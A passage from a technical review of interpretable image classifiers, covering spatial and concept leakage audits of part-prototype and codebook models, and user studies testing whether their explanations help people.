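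Low specificity can occur without leakage, because a bird with a black head often has black wings too. Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test but restricted attention in every layer to the patches of one part, so that nothing from the wing could enter the head's features. For DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels, specificity on birds rose from 0.019 to 0.070. On faces, whose attributes are less closely related, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. So without the restriction, features from one part of a face predicted the attributes of other parts almost as well as those of the part itself.

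Several backbones designed to keep information local did little better. SAM, a network trained to outline objects, had the highest unrestricted score on faces, at 0.094.

Aniraj and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where each finding may appear in different places. They checked whether the part with the strongest evidence for a finding overlapped at all with the area radiologists had marked. With RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases on average, and in 62% with restricted attention. So even without leakage, the strongest evidence often came from outside the marked area.

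### The isolation audit

Part specificity measures the information in a part's features, but a classifier might not use all of it. Tomczyk and colleagues measured how much existing classifiers depend on leaked information.

Tomczyk and colleagues audited the classifiers by encoding each explained region in isolation. They deleted all other patches from the input, so the transformer received only the region's patches, the class token and other auxiliary tokens. They first ran the trained classifiers this way without changing the weights, then retrained the last layers and the head with regions isolated in the same way.

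They also measured leakage in the image itself. Let e_n(x) be the evidence that the classifier reports for region n of image x. Let x_n be the image with every other region removed, and x_−n the image with only region n removed. Then

cross-part conflation = Σ_n |e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|

retained evidence = Σ_n |e_n(x_−n)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|

Suppose a classifier credits 3 points to a bird's head and 2 to its wing. If the head gets 2.4 points when only the head is visible, and the wing gets 1.5 when only the wing is visible, they lose 0.6 and 0.5 points, so conflation is (0.6 + 0.5) / 5 = 22%. If the head's position still gets 2.5 points after someone paints over the head, and the wing's position still gets 1.5 after someone paints over the wing, the classifier retains (2.5 + 1.5) / 5 = 80% of the evidence.

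The audit covered six classifiers, all with transformer backbones. ProtoPNet, ProtoViT, ProtoPFormer and a model by Zhu and colleagues are based on prototypes. PDiscoFormer divides objects into a fixed set of learned parts. SOP, from *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023), is designed to encode groups of patches separately. The table gives, as percentages, accuracy on the CUB bird dataset and the two leakage measures with removed regions painted in the mean colour.

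| Classifier | Original accuracy | Isolated | Retrained | Conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 85.6 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |

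ProtoViT is the clearest case of a classifier that is stable but not local. Its activation change was only 2.92% in the misalignment benchmark, though with a different backbone, but its accuracy fell almost to chance under isolation.

The figures for isolated parts probably overstate how much the networks depend on leakage, because the networks had never processed parts on their own. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points but regained 29 after retraining, so its parts contained most of the necessary information. ProtoViT's explained regions may be too small. It reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the larger parts from their own method.

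The retrained models' figures may reflect better training as well as isolation. SOP ended up more accurate than it was originally, and PDiscoFormer's accuracy on aircraft rose from 50.6% to 84.7%.

Retained evidence also has more than one possible cause. ProtoViT's evidence changed little whether the region itself or the other regions were removed. The information may be present in many places, but a similarity score that is high for almost any patch would produce the same figures. The filler can also contribute evidence. With blur instead of the mean colour, PDiscoFormer retained 108% of its original evidence.

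Tomczyk and colleagues did not audit ProtoQuant. A strict audit of a codebook classifier would involve encoding every patch separately. ProtoViT's result suggests that a backbone trained on whole images could lose much of its accuracy when patches are encoded this way.

### IsoPartFormer: separate streams for separate parts

Tomczyk and colleagues also built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that encodes parts in isolation during both training and use. It first separates the object from the background, then, without part annotations, divides the object into six parts meant to cover the same regions in every image. Each part passes through a transformer alone, with positions measured from that part's centre. Training adapts the last four of the 40 transformer layers to isolated parts and leaves the first 36 frozen.

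Each class c has a learned prototype P_ck for every part k. If f_k is the part's encoded vector, the part contributes

s × w_k × (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1)

to the class score, where s is a learned scale and w_k is the part's share of the object's area. A perfect match contributes 0 and any other match lowers the score. Some evidence depends on two parts together, so each of the 15 pairs also has a term, computed from those two parts alone and credited to the pair. The class score is the exact sum of these terms. There is no codebook and no counting, but the terms meet the condition that most codebook classifiers fail.

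Isolation lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same model using full attention. On birds, the larger version scored 91.9% with isolation and 92.6% with full attention. Averaged over 11 datasets, the larger version with isolation reached 94.3%. The best competitor with leakage averaged 93.7% using a smaller backbone, and IsoPartFormer averaged 93.0% with a backbone of that size.

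Tomczyk and colleagues also ran the test comparing claimed with actual effects. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the others. Some of this agreement follows from the design, because painting over a part can change only the terms that involve it, provided the division into parts stays the same.

A step-by-step version of the experiment shows the effect of isolation more directly. With a frozen backbone, isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Fine-tuning the last layers with full attention raised accuracy to 92.6%, but the correlation fell to 0.31 and conflation rose from 8.2% to 20.4%, so ordinary training favored moving information between parts.

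### Local evidence with misleading weights

SOP credits little evidence to the wrong patch, with a conflation of 1.7%, but its claimed contributions had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the actual effects. Evidence can therefore come from the patch it is credited to even when its claimed contribution barely predicts the effect of removing it.

SOP's structure offers a likely explanation. It selects up to 20 overlapping groups, each with 20% of the patches, and runs the backbone on each group separately. Its class score is

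Σ_i c_i × h(group i)

where h is the backbone's score for a group and c_i is the group's weight. The weights add up to 1 and depend on all the groups together.

Suppose three groups have scores of 10, 9 and 9 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They contribute 5, 2.7 and 1.8 points, for a total of 9.5. If the first group is removed and the other two share its weight in proportion to their own, the total falls by only 0.5, to 9, although the explanation credits that group with 5 points. If the second is removed instead, the total rises to 9.7, although the explanation credits that group with 2.7 points in favour of the class. In the real system, removing a group can also lead SOP to choose different groups.

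In You and colleagues' own tests, SOP had the best deletion and insertion scores of 15 methods. Those scores depend only on the order of the contributions, not their sizes. A codebook classifier avoids this particular problem because its weights are the same for every image.

### Can the choice of parts reveal the label?

SOP and IsoPartFormer both encode parts separately, but they use the whole image to decide where the parts are, so the choice of parts can carry information about the rest of the image. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) proves that a network trained to select features can predict the class itself and signal it to a second network through its selection. For example, it could select the top left patch for every zebra and the top right patch for every horse. The second network would learn to predict the label from the patch's position and ignore its pixels.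 If training penalises long explanations, it favours signalling the class with a single feature.

*Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a related omission. Some features matter only because they determine which other features are relevant. If the background determined whether hooves or horns were useful, the selector could use the background to choose the hooves, then show only the hooves. The explanation would omit the background even though it had affected the decision.

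You et al. tested SOP for such signals by training a separate network to predict the label from the shapes of the groups alone. Its accuracy was 0.10%, no better than chance. Accuracy was 13.40% for groups derived from one post hoc method, so the test can detect a signal. A different network might find information that this one missed.

In IsoPartFormer, class information from the whole object could in principle reach the final classifier through the shapes of the parts. The transformer features that define the parts are computed from the whole object, and they affect which patches each part includes, where its centre lies and how much weight w_k it gets. The division assigns 1,024 grid positions to six parts or the background, so it can encode more than the eight bits needed to identify one of 200 bird species. Tomczyk and colleagues train the division first, separately from the final classifier,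 so the two cannot jointly learn to pass class information through the shapes. But the division's training also uses a classification task, and the final classifier can learn from any class information in the shapes.

The audit probably doesn't test this route. IsoPartFormer's conflation is exactly zero, which suggests that Tomczyk and colleagues kept the division fixed when they removed the other parts. Otherwise the remaining part would make up the whole object, and its weight would rise to 1. In another test, they replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species, and the other parts' terms changed by up to 0.044. The separate encoding cannot have caused this small change, so it may have come through the division or the weights. The true shape of a beak or wing is legitimate evidence, but the description "computed only from its own pixels" is accurate only once the parts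 have been chosen.

Codebook classifiers with a fixed grid don't have this problem, because every patch has the same place and size in every image.

### What the remedies give up

The simplest way to guarantee that a patch's evidence comes from that patch is to use a small receptive field. BagNet's features cannot depend on anything outside their square patches, however the network is trained. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calculates the exact receptive field of each feature and displays that region instead of an enlarged activation map. In a deep network, that region may be the entire photograph, so the paper also looks for backbones that balance localisation and accuracy.

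Models with narrower receptive fields are usually less accurate. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG-16, which has a narrower field, ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 7.0%, but its accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 71.0%. In a comparison by You and colleagues on a subset of ImageNet, BagNet had an error rate of 50.1%, SOP 26.7% and an unrestricted transformer 9.7%. BagNet's older backbone may account for some of that gap.

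The loss also has a mathematical cause. Suppose a feature counts only when another is present, as when stripes indicate a zebra only on a horse-shaped body. Adding either feature alone changes the correct score by 0, and adding both changes it by 1. A sum gives the features fixed contributions a and b, so its total error over the three cases is |a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|, which is at least 1. You et al. prove a more general lower bound for sums over single features and find that it grows exponentially with the number of features. The growth is partly due to their measure, which adds the errors over all subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. They also prove that sums over suitable groups can avoid the error. IsoPartFormer's pair terms serve the same purpose and raised its accuracy on birds by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of images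 where the separate parts were most ambiguous.

Isolated encoding allows larger regions and keeps more accuracy, but it requires extra computation. Aniraj and colleagues say their two-stage version takes about twice as much computation as a single pass. The separation must also be strict. On chest X-rays, the strongest evidence overlapped the marked area in 58% of cases without the second stage. With the second stage, the figure was 28% for soft masks, which let a little information through from outside each part, and 56% for hard masks. It rose to 76% only when the network used hard masks for its predictions and soft ones to calculate gradients, so that it could learn better part boundaries without leakage in its output.

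A simpler option is to cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. This reduced TesNet's activation change from 3.4% to 0.1% and raised its accuracy from 81.6% to 82.6%. The network becomes more stable, but its receptive field stays the same, so the evidence credited to a patch may still come from outside it.

A codebook classifier could have both an exact sum and local evidence if it encoded every patch separately. The lung tissue classifier of Ardan and colleagues already encodes its tiles this way, though it compares histograms instead of adding up counts with a linear head. But the code for a patch then can't use the surrounding image, so close views of a zebra's flank and a striped awning might get the same code.

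## Do the codes mean what their example patches suggest?

Even when a patch's code depends only on that patch, people can misunderstand what the code means. If a zebra's flank and a striped awning get the same code, a display that shows only flanks will lead people to call the code "zebra stripes". People usually choose such a name by looking at the patches that match the code best, so its accuracy depends on how well those patches represent all the patches that get the code.

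### What the best matches leave out

Suppose 10,000 patches in the training images are assigned code 17, and the display shows the ten closest to the code's vector. All ten may be zebra flanks, while the other 9,990 include awnings, fences and radiator grilles. In a classifier that counts, a patch that barely qualifies for code 17 adds as much to the zebra score as the closest one. With maximum pooling, a weak match affects the score only if the image has no stronger one. A random sample of the code's patches would therefore describe a counting classifier better than the top ten.

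One code may also cover features that look nothing alike. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with clip art of two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A person would look for two separate features. But many part-prototype classifiers are trained so that images of the same class share prototypes, so they could learn a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs. If the patches that match it best all show dogs, nobody looking at them will guess that it also responds to suns.

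Clustering builds a codebook without class labels, but it can merge features for another reason. It assigns every patch to a code, so when there are more kinds of patch than codes, some kinds must share a code.

### Close in feature space, different to the eye

People who read a display assume that patches with similar feature vectors look similar, and that similar-looking patches have similar vectors. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both assumptions on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* and found exceptions to each.

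Their first experiment started with a correctly classified photograph in which, for example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. They searched for noise that would make the prototype match the head less and the stomach more, without changing any pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. People can't see such noise, and the predicted label stayed correct, but the "head" prototype now matched the stomach best.

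To test how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to another place. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. One success in five attempts is a lenient criterion, and the test used noise designed to fool the network, which ordinary photographs do not contain. Still, the experiment shows that two patches can have very similar vectors and look nothing alike. Training on deliberately perturbed images reduced the success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34, but it also reduced their accuracy, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

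The second experiment is closer to something that could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and applied strong JPEG compression to their training photographs, as if these had come from a different source. The ResNet-18 version classified 80.2% of the test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the first 100, whose accuracy must have dropped by about 71 percentage points.

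The prototypes' similarities also fell sharply when the photographs were not compressed, although the photographs looked almost the same to people. With compression, the explanations had seemed sensible, with a head matched to a head. The example patches contained the compression artefacts that the network relied on, but nobody would think to mention them when naming the prototype.

Compressing a random half of the training images, whatever their species, largely removed the difference. The ResNet-18 version then scored 74.7% with compression and 76.3% without, and the similarities changed less erratically. PIP-Net applies the same idea by training on altered versions of each patch, which makes the codes less sensitive to the alterations its designers thought of, but not necessarily to others.

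### Birds recognised by car parts

Part-prototype classifiers often replace each learned prototype with the nearest feature vector from a real training patch, so that people can look at that patch. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how much the choice of picture matters. They trained ProtoViT to recognise bird species, replaced every prototype with the nearest vector from photographs of cars, and fine-tuned the result. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that were not in the dataset. The table shows accuracy on the original birds, in percent:

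| Backbone | Original prototypes | From other bird species | From cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

With the first backbone, car parts worked as well as parts of unfamiliar birds. In one explanation, the strongest evidence for a least auklet was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

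Each altered prototype probably responds to much the same bird parts as before, because its new vector was the closest available to the old one. The biggest change was to the picture attached to it. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that people who see a bird's eye next to another bird's eye may be experiencing confirmation bias, since the network does nearly as well when the second picture shows a headlight.

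PIP-Net does not replace its prototypes with training patches, so this particular manipulation doesn't apply to it. In a codebook fitted by clustering, each code is an average of many vectors and isn't tied to any one picture. Whoever builds the display chooses which images the example patches come from. Baniecki and Biecek found that the same prototype's nearest patches were black wings among bird photographs and black doors among car photographs.

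### Checking codes against labelled parts

The bird photographs in CUB come with the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak and the left wing, so researchers can check whether a code consistently appears on the same part.

Nauta and colleagues define the purity of a code from the ten images that match it best. They take a 32-by-32-pixel patch around each match and check which labelled parts have their centre inside. If the centre of the beak lies in nine of the ten patches, and no other part's centre lies in more, the purity is 0.9. A classifier's purity is the average over all the codes it uses.

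Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, use all the test images of a prototype's class instead of the best ten. They draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around the strongest match in each image and note which parts lie inside. A prototype is consistent if the same part is in the box in at least 80% of the images, and the consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass. Their stability score is the percentage of cases in which random noise does not change which parts are in the box.

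The consistency and stability columns give the range over five convolutional backbones. The purity figures are for ResNet backbones unless the table names another.

| Classifier | Purity | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.14 | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 |
| TesNet | – | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 |
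| Huang and colleagues | – | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 0.65 | – | – |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.93 | – | – |
| ProtoQuant, frozen backbone | 0.47 | – | – |

On every backbone, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail the consistency test, even though each was supposed to stand for one part. Huang and colleagues trace some of these failures to the way ProtoPNet treats classes, which requires a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing to ignore the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. They let each prototype count only towards its own class, and trained the deep layers to preserve the spatial pattern of the shallow ones. On ResNet-34, the first change raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%, and the second raised it to 70.6%. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports further gains of 3.8 to 9.4 points over earlier work on four backbones.

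Purity and consistency can rank models differently. ProtoPool's prototypes are more consistent than ProtoPNet's but less pure, possibly because ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. Purity compares a prototype's ten best-matching images from any class, while consistency compares images of a single class. A test across classes is more relevant for a codebook, because all classes share its codes.

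PIP-Net's high purity of 0.93 depends on its backbone setup as well as its training method. Nauta and colleagues modified the backbone to produce a 26-by-26 grid and fine-tuned the whole backbone. When Janusz and colleagues gave PIP-Net the usual 7-by-7 grid and fine-tuned only the last stage of the backbone, purity fell to 0.34, below ProtoQuant's 0.47. They changed both at once, so it isn't clear which matters more. Training on the species labels also helped. Before that stage, the ConvNeXt version had a purity of only 0.60.

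High purity doesn't show exactly what a code responds to, since a code can have perfect purity whether it responds to every head or only to heads with compression artefacts. Nauta and colleagues note that a code for "anything bright blue" makes sense to people but gets a low purity because blue occurs on many parts. Huang and colleagues' box covers a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so it often contains several parts of a small bird, and a prototype can pass their test without singling out one part.

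Parts are easier to separate in the cartoon birds of FunnyBirds, for which *Tell me why* (2025) adapts the consistency and stability scores.

### A measure without part labels

Most datasets have no labelled parts, and existing labels may not fit the codes. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that explains its decisions with features from a sparse autoencoder. The paper shows one concept for a ship's mast, which the annotators had not labelled, and another for the white stripe on a dog's face, which they had labelled only as part of the head. It proposes the C²-score, which uses a second network, DINOv2, to measure whether a concept responds to similar things.

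For each image I in which the concept is active, a heat map shows which pixels activated it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues average DINOv2's features over the image, weighting each pixel by the heat map, to get one vector e_I. They then compare these vectors between images:

consistency = Σ_{I≠J} s_I × s_J × cos(e_I, e_J)

Here s_I is the image's share of the concept's total activation, so images that activate the concept strongly count for more. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of an imaginary concept with random heat maps. The subtraction is necessary because any two photographs have something in common, especially if they belong to the same class.

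FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, against 0.09 for the individual channels of a comparable network. In a study, 38 volunteers also rated FaCT's concepts as easier to interpret than the channels. Some participants saw only the ten images that activated a concept most strongly, while others also saw the heat maps. For one concept, an upward curve, the heat maps raised the average rating by 2.5 points on a five-point scale, because it was unclear from the full images alone what they were supposed to have in common.

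The formula favours concepts that are spread evenly over many images. If one image accounts for 90% of a concept's activation, the consistency can't exceed 0.19 however alike the images are, because the sum leaves out each image's comparison with itself. The score also depends on how similar the images are in the features of a second network, DINOv2. Those features may not capture compression artefacts, which people also overlook. They are also prone to spatial leakage, so two patches of grass might appear similar because each was next to a zebra.

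### How much can a count vector hold?

Even a code that always appears on the same part can carry information beyond the meaning people give it, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose the patches for two codes both look like grass to people. Because of slight differences in light, the backbone tends to produce one code in photographs of zebras and the other in photographs of horses. The head learns a positive zebra weight for the first and a negative zebra weight for the second. The classifier will be accurate, but a person who names both codes "grass" will find the explanation baffling.

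A count vector has ample room for such information. With 49 patches and 512 codes, the number of possible count vectors equals the number of ways to choose 49 items from 560:

C(49 + 512 − 1, 49) = C(560, 49) ≈ 2^236

One count vector can therefore hold up to 236 bits, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10. Recording only whether each code is present lowers the limit only to about 229 bits, because there are about 2^229 ways to choose 1 to 49 codes out of 512.

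Most of these combinations will never occur in a photograph, so a real count vector carries far less than 236 bits. But the calculation rules out one argument for codebooks, that reducing an image to a few dozen code numbers leaves no room for anything except the visible features, because identifying the class takes less than a twentieth of the 236 bits.

### Meaningless concepts can be accurate

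Researchers have studied leakage mostly in concept bottleneck models, where every concept has a name from the start and a wrong meaning is easier to detect. The simplest reason to distrust their accuracy is algebraic. Let z be a feature vector of 512 numbers, and let the original class score be w · z. Now invent 512 "concepts", each of which is a random weighted sum of the features, and collect their scores in the vector c = Rz. A random square matrix R almost certainly has an inverse, so

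(wR⁻¹) · c = w · z

A linear head on the random concepts can thus reproduce every class score exactly, so the classifier is as accurate as before. With enough concepts, high accuracy is no evidence that any of them is meaningful. The car prototypes of Baniecki and Biecek probably work for a similar reason. If a network measures a patch's similarity to enough reference points, the similarities determine the patch's position in feature space, whatever the reference points depict.

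The proof requires graded scores. A hard code assignment discards the exact position of each feature vector, so a linear head on the counts cannot recover w · z exactly. But random codes would still divide the feature space into regions, and the regions an image's patches fall into could be quite predictive of its class.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, the model predicts the label using information in the image that the concepts don't express. In interconcept leakage, the score for one concept carries information about another, as when the score for "red" depends on whether the object is edible. According to the paper, controlled task leakage is acceptable when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the model could not be accurate otherwise, but interconcept leakage is always undesirable.

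*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) provides an information-theoretic score for each kind of leakage. The concepts-task score measures unintended information about the label in the concepts, and the interconcept score measures unintended information about other concepts. Both scores strongly predicted how a model behaved when people corrected its concepts, and did so better than earlier measures. This is a useful check on the scores, because correcting "red" cannot work as intended if the head has learned to use "red" as evidence of something else. As a case study, the paper examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number. These vectors let information about the label through by design, and the study also found leakage between concepts.

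### An audit of bird concepts

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a bottleneck model's accuracy comes from leakage. The researchers first gave several classifiers the annotators' yes-or-no answers for 112 attributes of each bird, without the photograph. The best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. A standard concept bottleneck model identified 72.6% and a concept embedding model 76.9%, supposedly from the same attributes.

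Part of the gap is harmless. A single annotator described each image, sometimes wrongly, and a model can detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label does not record. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference point rather than an upper limit.

But the usual training labels also make leakage more likely. Researchers normally take a majority vote over all images of a species and give every image the result, so a photograph can be labeled "has black legs" even if the legs are hidden. These labels match the descriptions of individual images only about 82% of the time. Both models scored 95% on these labels, so they must often have inferred the attribute from the species instead of detecting it in the image.

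To find out how species information gets into the concept scores, the audit trained a series of models only to predict concepts, then fitted a linear classifier to their scores:

| Backbone | Receptive field | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
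| BagNet | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores contain about as much species information as the annotations do. The extra information in the ResNet's scores probably comes from outside the relevant part of the bird, although the two backbones differ in other ways too. Smaller patches also remove legitimate evidence, since a 9-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing. Training the 33-pixel model on concepts and species together raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

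Restricting the evidence to small patches did not ensure that concepts responded to the parts they were named after. Saralajew and colleagues located the patch with the strongest response for each concept and compared it with the labelled part. With species-wide labels, the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model had learned to predict a bird's body, wings and tail from its head, which is the best clue to its species. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59% for heads, 46% for bodies, 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

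In the concept embedding model, blurring the part of the image relevant to a concept lowered that concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone inspecting the concept scores could not have told why.

### What carries over to codes without names

A concept called "red wing" is mislabeled if it responds to the bird's head. A code identified only by a number, such as code 17, can't be mislabeled until someone names it, so not all of these findings apply to codebook classifiers.

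The gap between 37.5% and 72.6% has no direct counterpart in a codebook classifier, because no annotator has recorded which codes appear in an image. The codes are fitted without concept labels, so the classifier avoids the problem of species-wide labels. The counts are the only input to its head, so the head can't bypass the codes as it can in a concept embedding model.

A small receptive field is even more useful here than in a bottleneck model, because people name the codes after seeing the example patches. In the audited model, the names were chosen first and the evidence had to fit them. If a code responds to a bird's head and the backbone's receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, the example patches will show heads, and nobody will name the code "red wing".

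Here too, training on class labels can make a code drift towards whatever separates the classes. This can happen in PIP-Net, which trains its backbone on the labels, and in ProtoQuant, whose optional fine-tuning moves the codes. A codebook fitted to a frozen backbone and then kept fixed avoids this drift, but most backbones already learned their features from class labels.

Once people have named the codes, they can also carry out the first step of the audit. They could mark every patch in a set of test images that shows stripes, grass or a hoof, and feed these counts to the unchanged head. If accuracy fell sharply, the classifier's own counts must have contained information that the names leave out. Some of the loss could also come from mistakes in marking patches, so the comparison would need a second set of markings to show how much people disagree.

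### What sparsity and hard assignment achieve

Designers of interpretable classifiers usually address worries about leakage by using few codes and making each one either present or absent. Both measures make explanations easier to check, but neither guarantees that a code means what its example patches suggest.

PIP-Net is the strongest example in favor of sparsity. It needs about four codes to explain a predicted bird species, and its ConvNeXt version has the highest purity of the classifiers compared above. But sparsity alone doesn't explain that purity, because among the older classifiers that Nauta and colleagues tested, those with fewer prototypes were less pure. ProtoPNet, with 2,000 prototypes, had a purity of 0.46, while ProtoPool and ProtoTree, with 202 each, had 0.36 and 0.14. This would be expected if a small set of prototypes has to cover unrelated things, such as suns and dogs.

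Sparsity still leaves enough room for leakage. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose four of PIP-Net's 495 codes, so the choice can carry about 31 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) examined several kinds of sparse bottleneck model and found that high accuracy often came with lower precision, the share of active concepts that are really in the image. They warn against the more common measure, which also gives credit for leaving absent concepts inactive. If only 5 of 100 concepts apply to an image, a model that never activates any concept scores 95% on that measure.

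A short explanation can also be incomplete. If it lists the four largest contributions, dozens of smaller ones may add up to more. *Tell me why* proposes printing the share of the score that comes from the listed prototypes, which a codebook classifier can calculate exactly.

Hard assignment removes the information in graded scores, where 0.71 and 0.74 could stand for different species. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by turning their models' concept scores into yes or no. The effect depended on the training labels:

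| Model and training labels | Species accuracy from graded scores | From yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, species-wide labels | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding, species-wide labels | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, labels for each image | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding, labels for each image | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With species-wide labels, rounding the scores made almost no difference. Each species has its own pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers, so a model that has recognised the species can still encode it in rounded scores.

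Hard assignment makes a code easier to audit. Patches with the same hard code count equally, so all the information in a code lies in which patches receive it. An auditor can check a code by drawing a random sample of its patches. If all 100 patches in a sample show stripes, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the code's patches show something else.

Such an audit takes a lot of work, since a codebook of 4,000 codes would require looking at 400,000 patches. It also finds only what people can see. A random sample from Hoffmann and colleagues' compressed species would have shown one ordinary bird's head after another. To find the artefacts, the auditor would have needed to save the same photographs without compression and check whether the heads were still assigned the same codes.

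## Do these explanations help people predict and correct a classifier?

Most people who use a classifier see one photograph, one label and one short explanation, and decide within seconds how to interpret them, whereas an auditor with enough time can look at a hundred patches for every code. The explanation might help users notice that the label is wrong, predict what the classifier will do, or correct a fault in it. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another, so each needs its own evidence.

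### Noticing a wrong label

An exact explanation doesn't expose an error by itself. The classifier always predicts the class whose features add up to the highest score, whether that class is right or wrong. If it labels a striped awning "zebra", the display will show strong evidence for "zebra", and the viewer has to notice that the outlined stripes are on an awning. This is easy to notice, but errors are much harder to spot when the classes look alike, as two species of sparrow can.

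In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran studies with nearly 1,000 participants on four methods: Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and rated their confidence in the prediction. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

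The 60% figure alone doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust, because people may have believed the predictions anyway. The choice among four is better evidence, because believing every prediction doesn't help a participant choose. Participants still valued the explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if its accuracy were 6.2 to 10.9% higher.

None of the participants who judged ProtoPNet or ProtoTree saw a complete explanation. ProtoPNet explains each prediction with ten prototypes, each with a source image, a heat map, a similarity score and a weight. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed most of this detail and kept the matched pairs of patches. ProtoTree can make ten decisions per image, but participants made only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for hiding the activation values and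 for relying on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, because such ratings vary greatly between people. The objection is fair, but with the numbers restored, participants would mainly have learned which class the model scored highest, not whether that class was correct.

Experts are better able to judge the patches. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested six ophthalmologists, three of whom were also authors, with a version of BagNet that detects early diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The model uses 33-pixel squares, and a training penalty pushes most of their evidence towards zero. It correctly classified 90.6% of 6,956 test photographs, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

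The ophthalmologists graded 60 photographs in each of three conditions: without help, with the model's label and confidence, and with up to 12 boxes around the squares that contributed most.

| | No help | Label and confidence | Label, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
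| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the model's label. Djoumessi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them, so a reader who copied every label would have scored 75%. The boxes added 12 points over the label alone for mild disease, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The clearest benefit of the boxes was that readers worked faster. Practice is unlikely to explain this, because readers were no faster with the label alone than without help.

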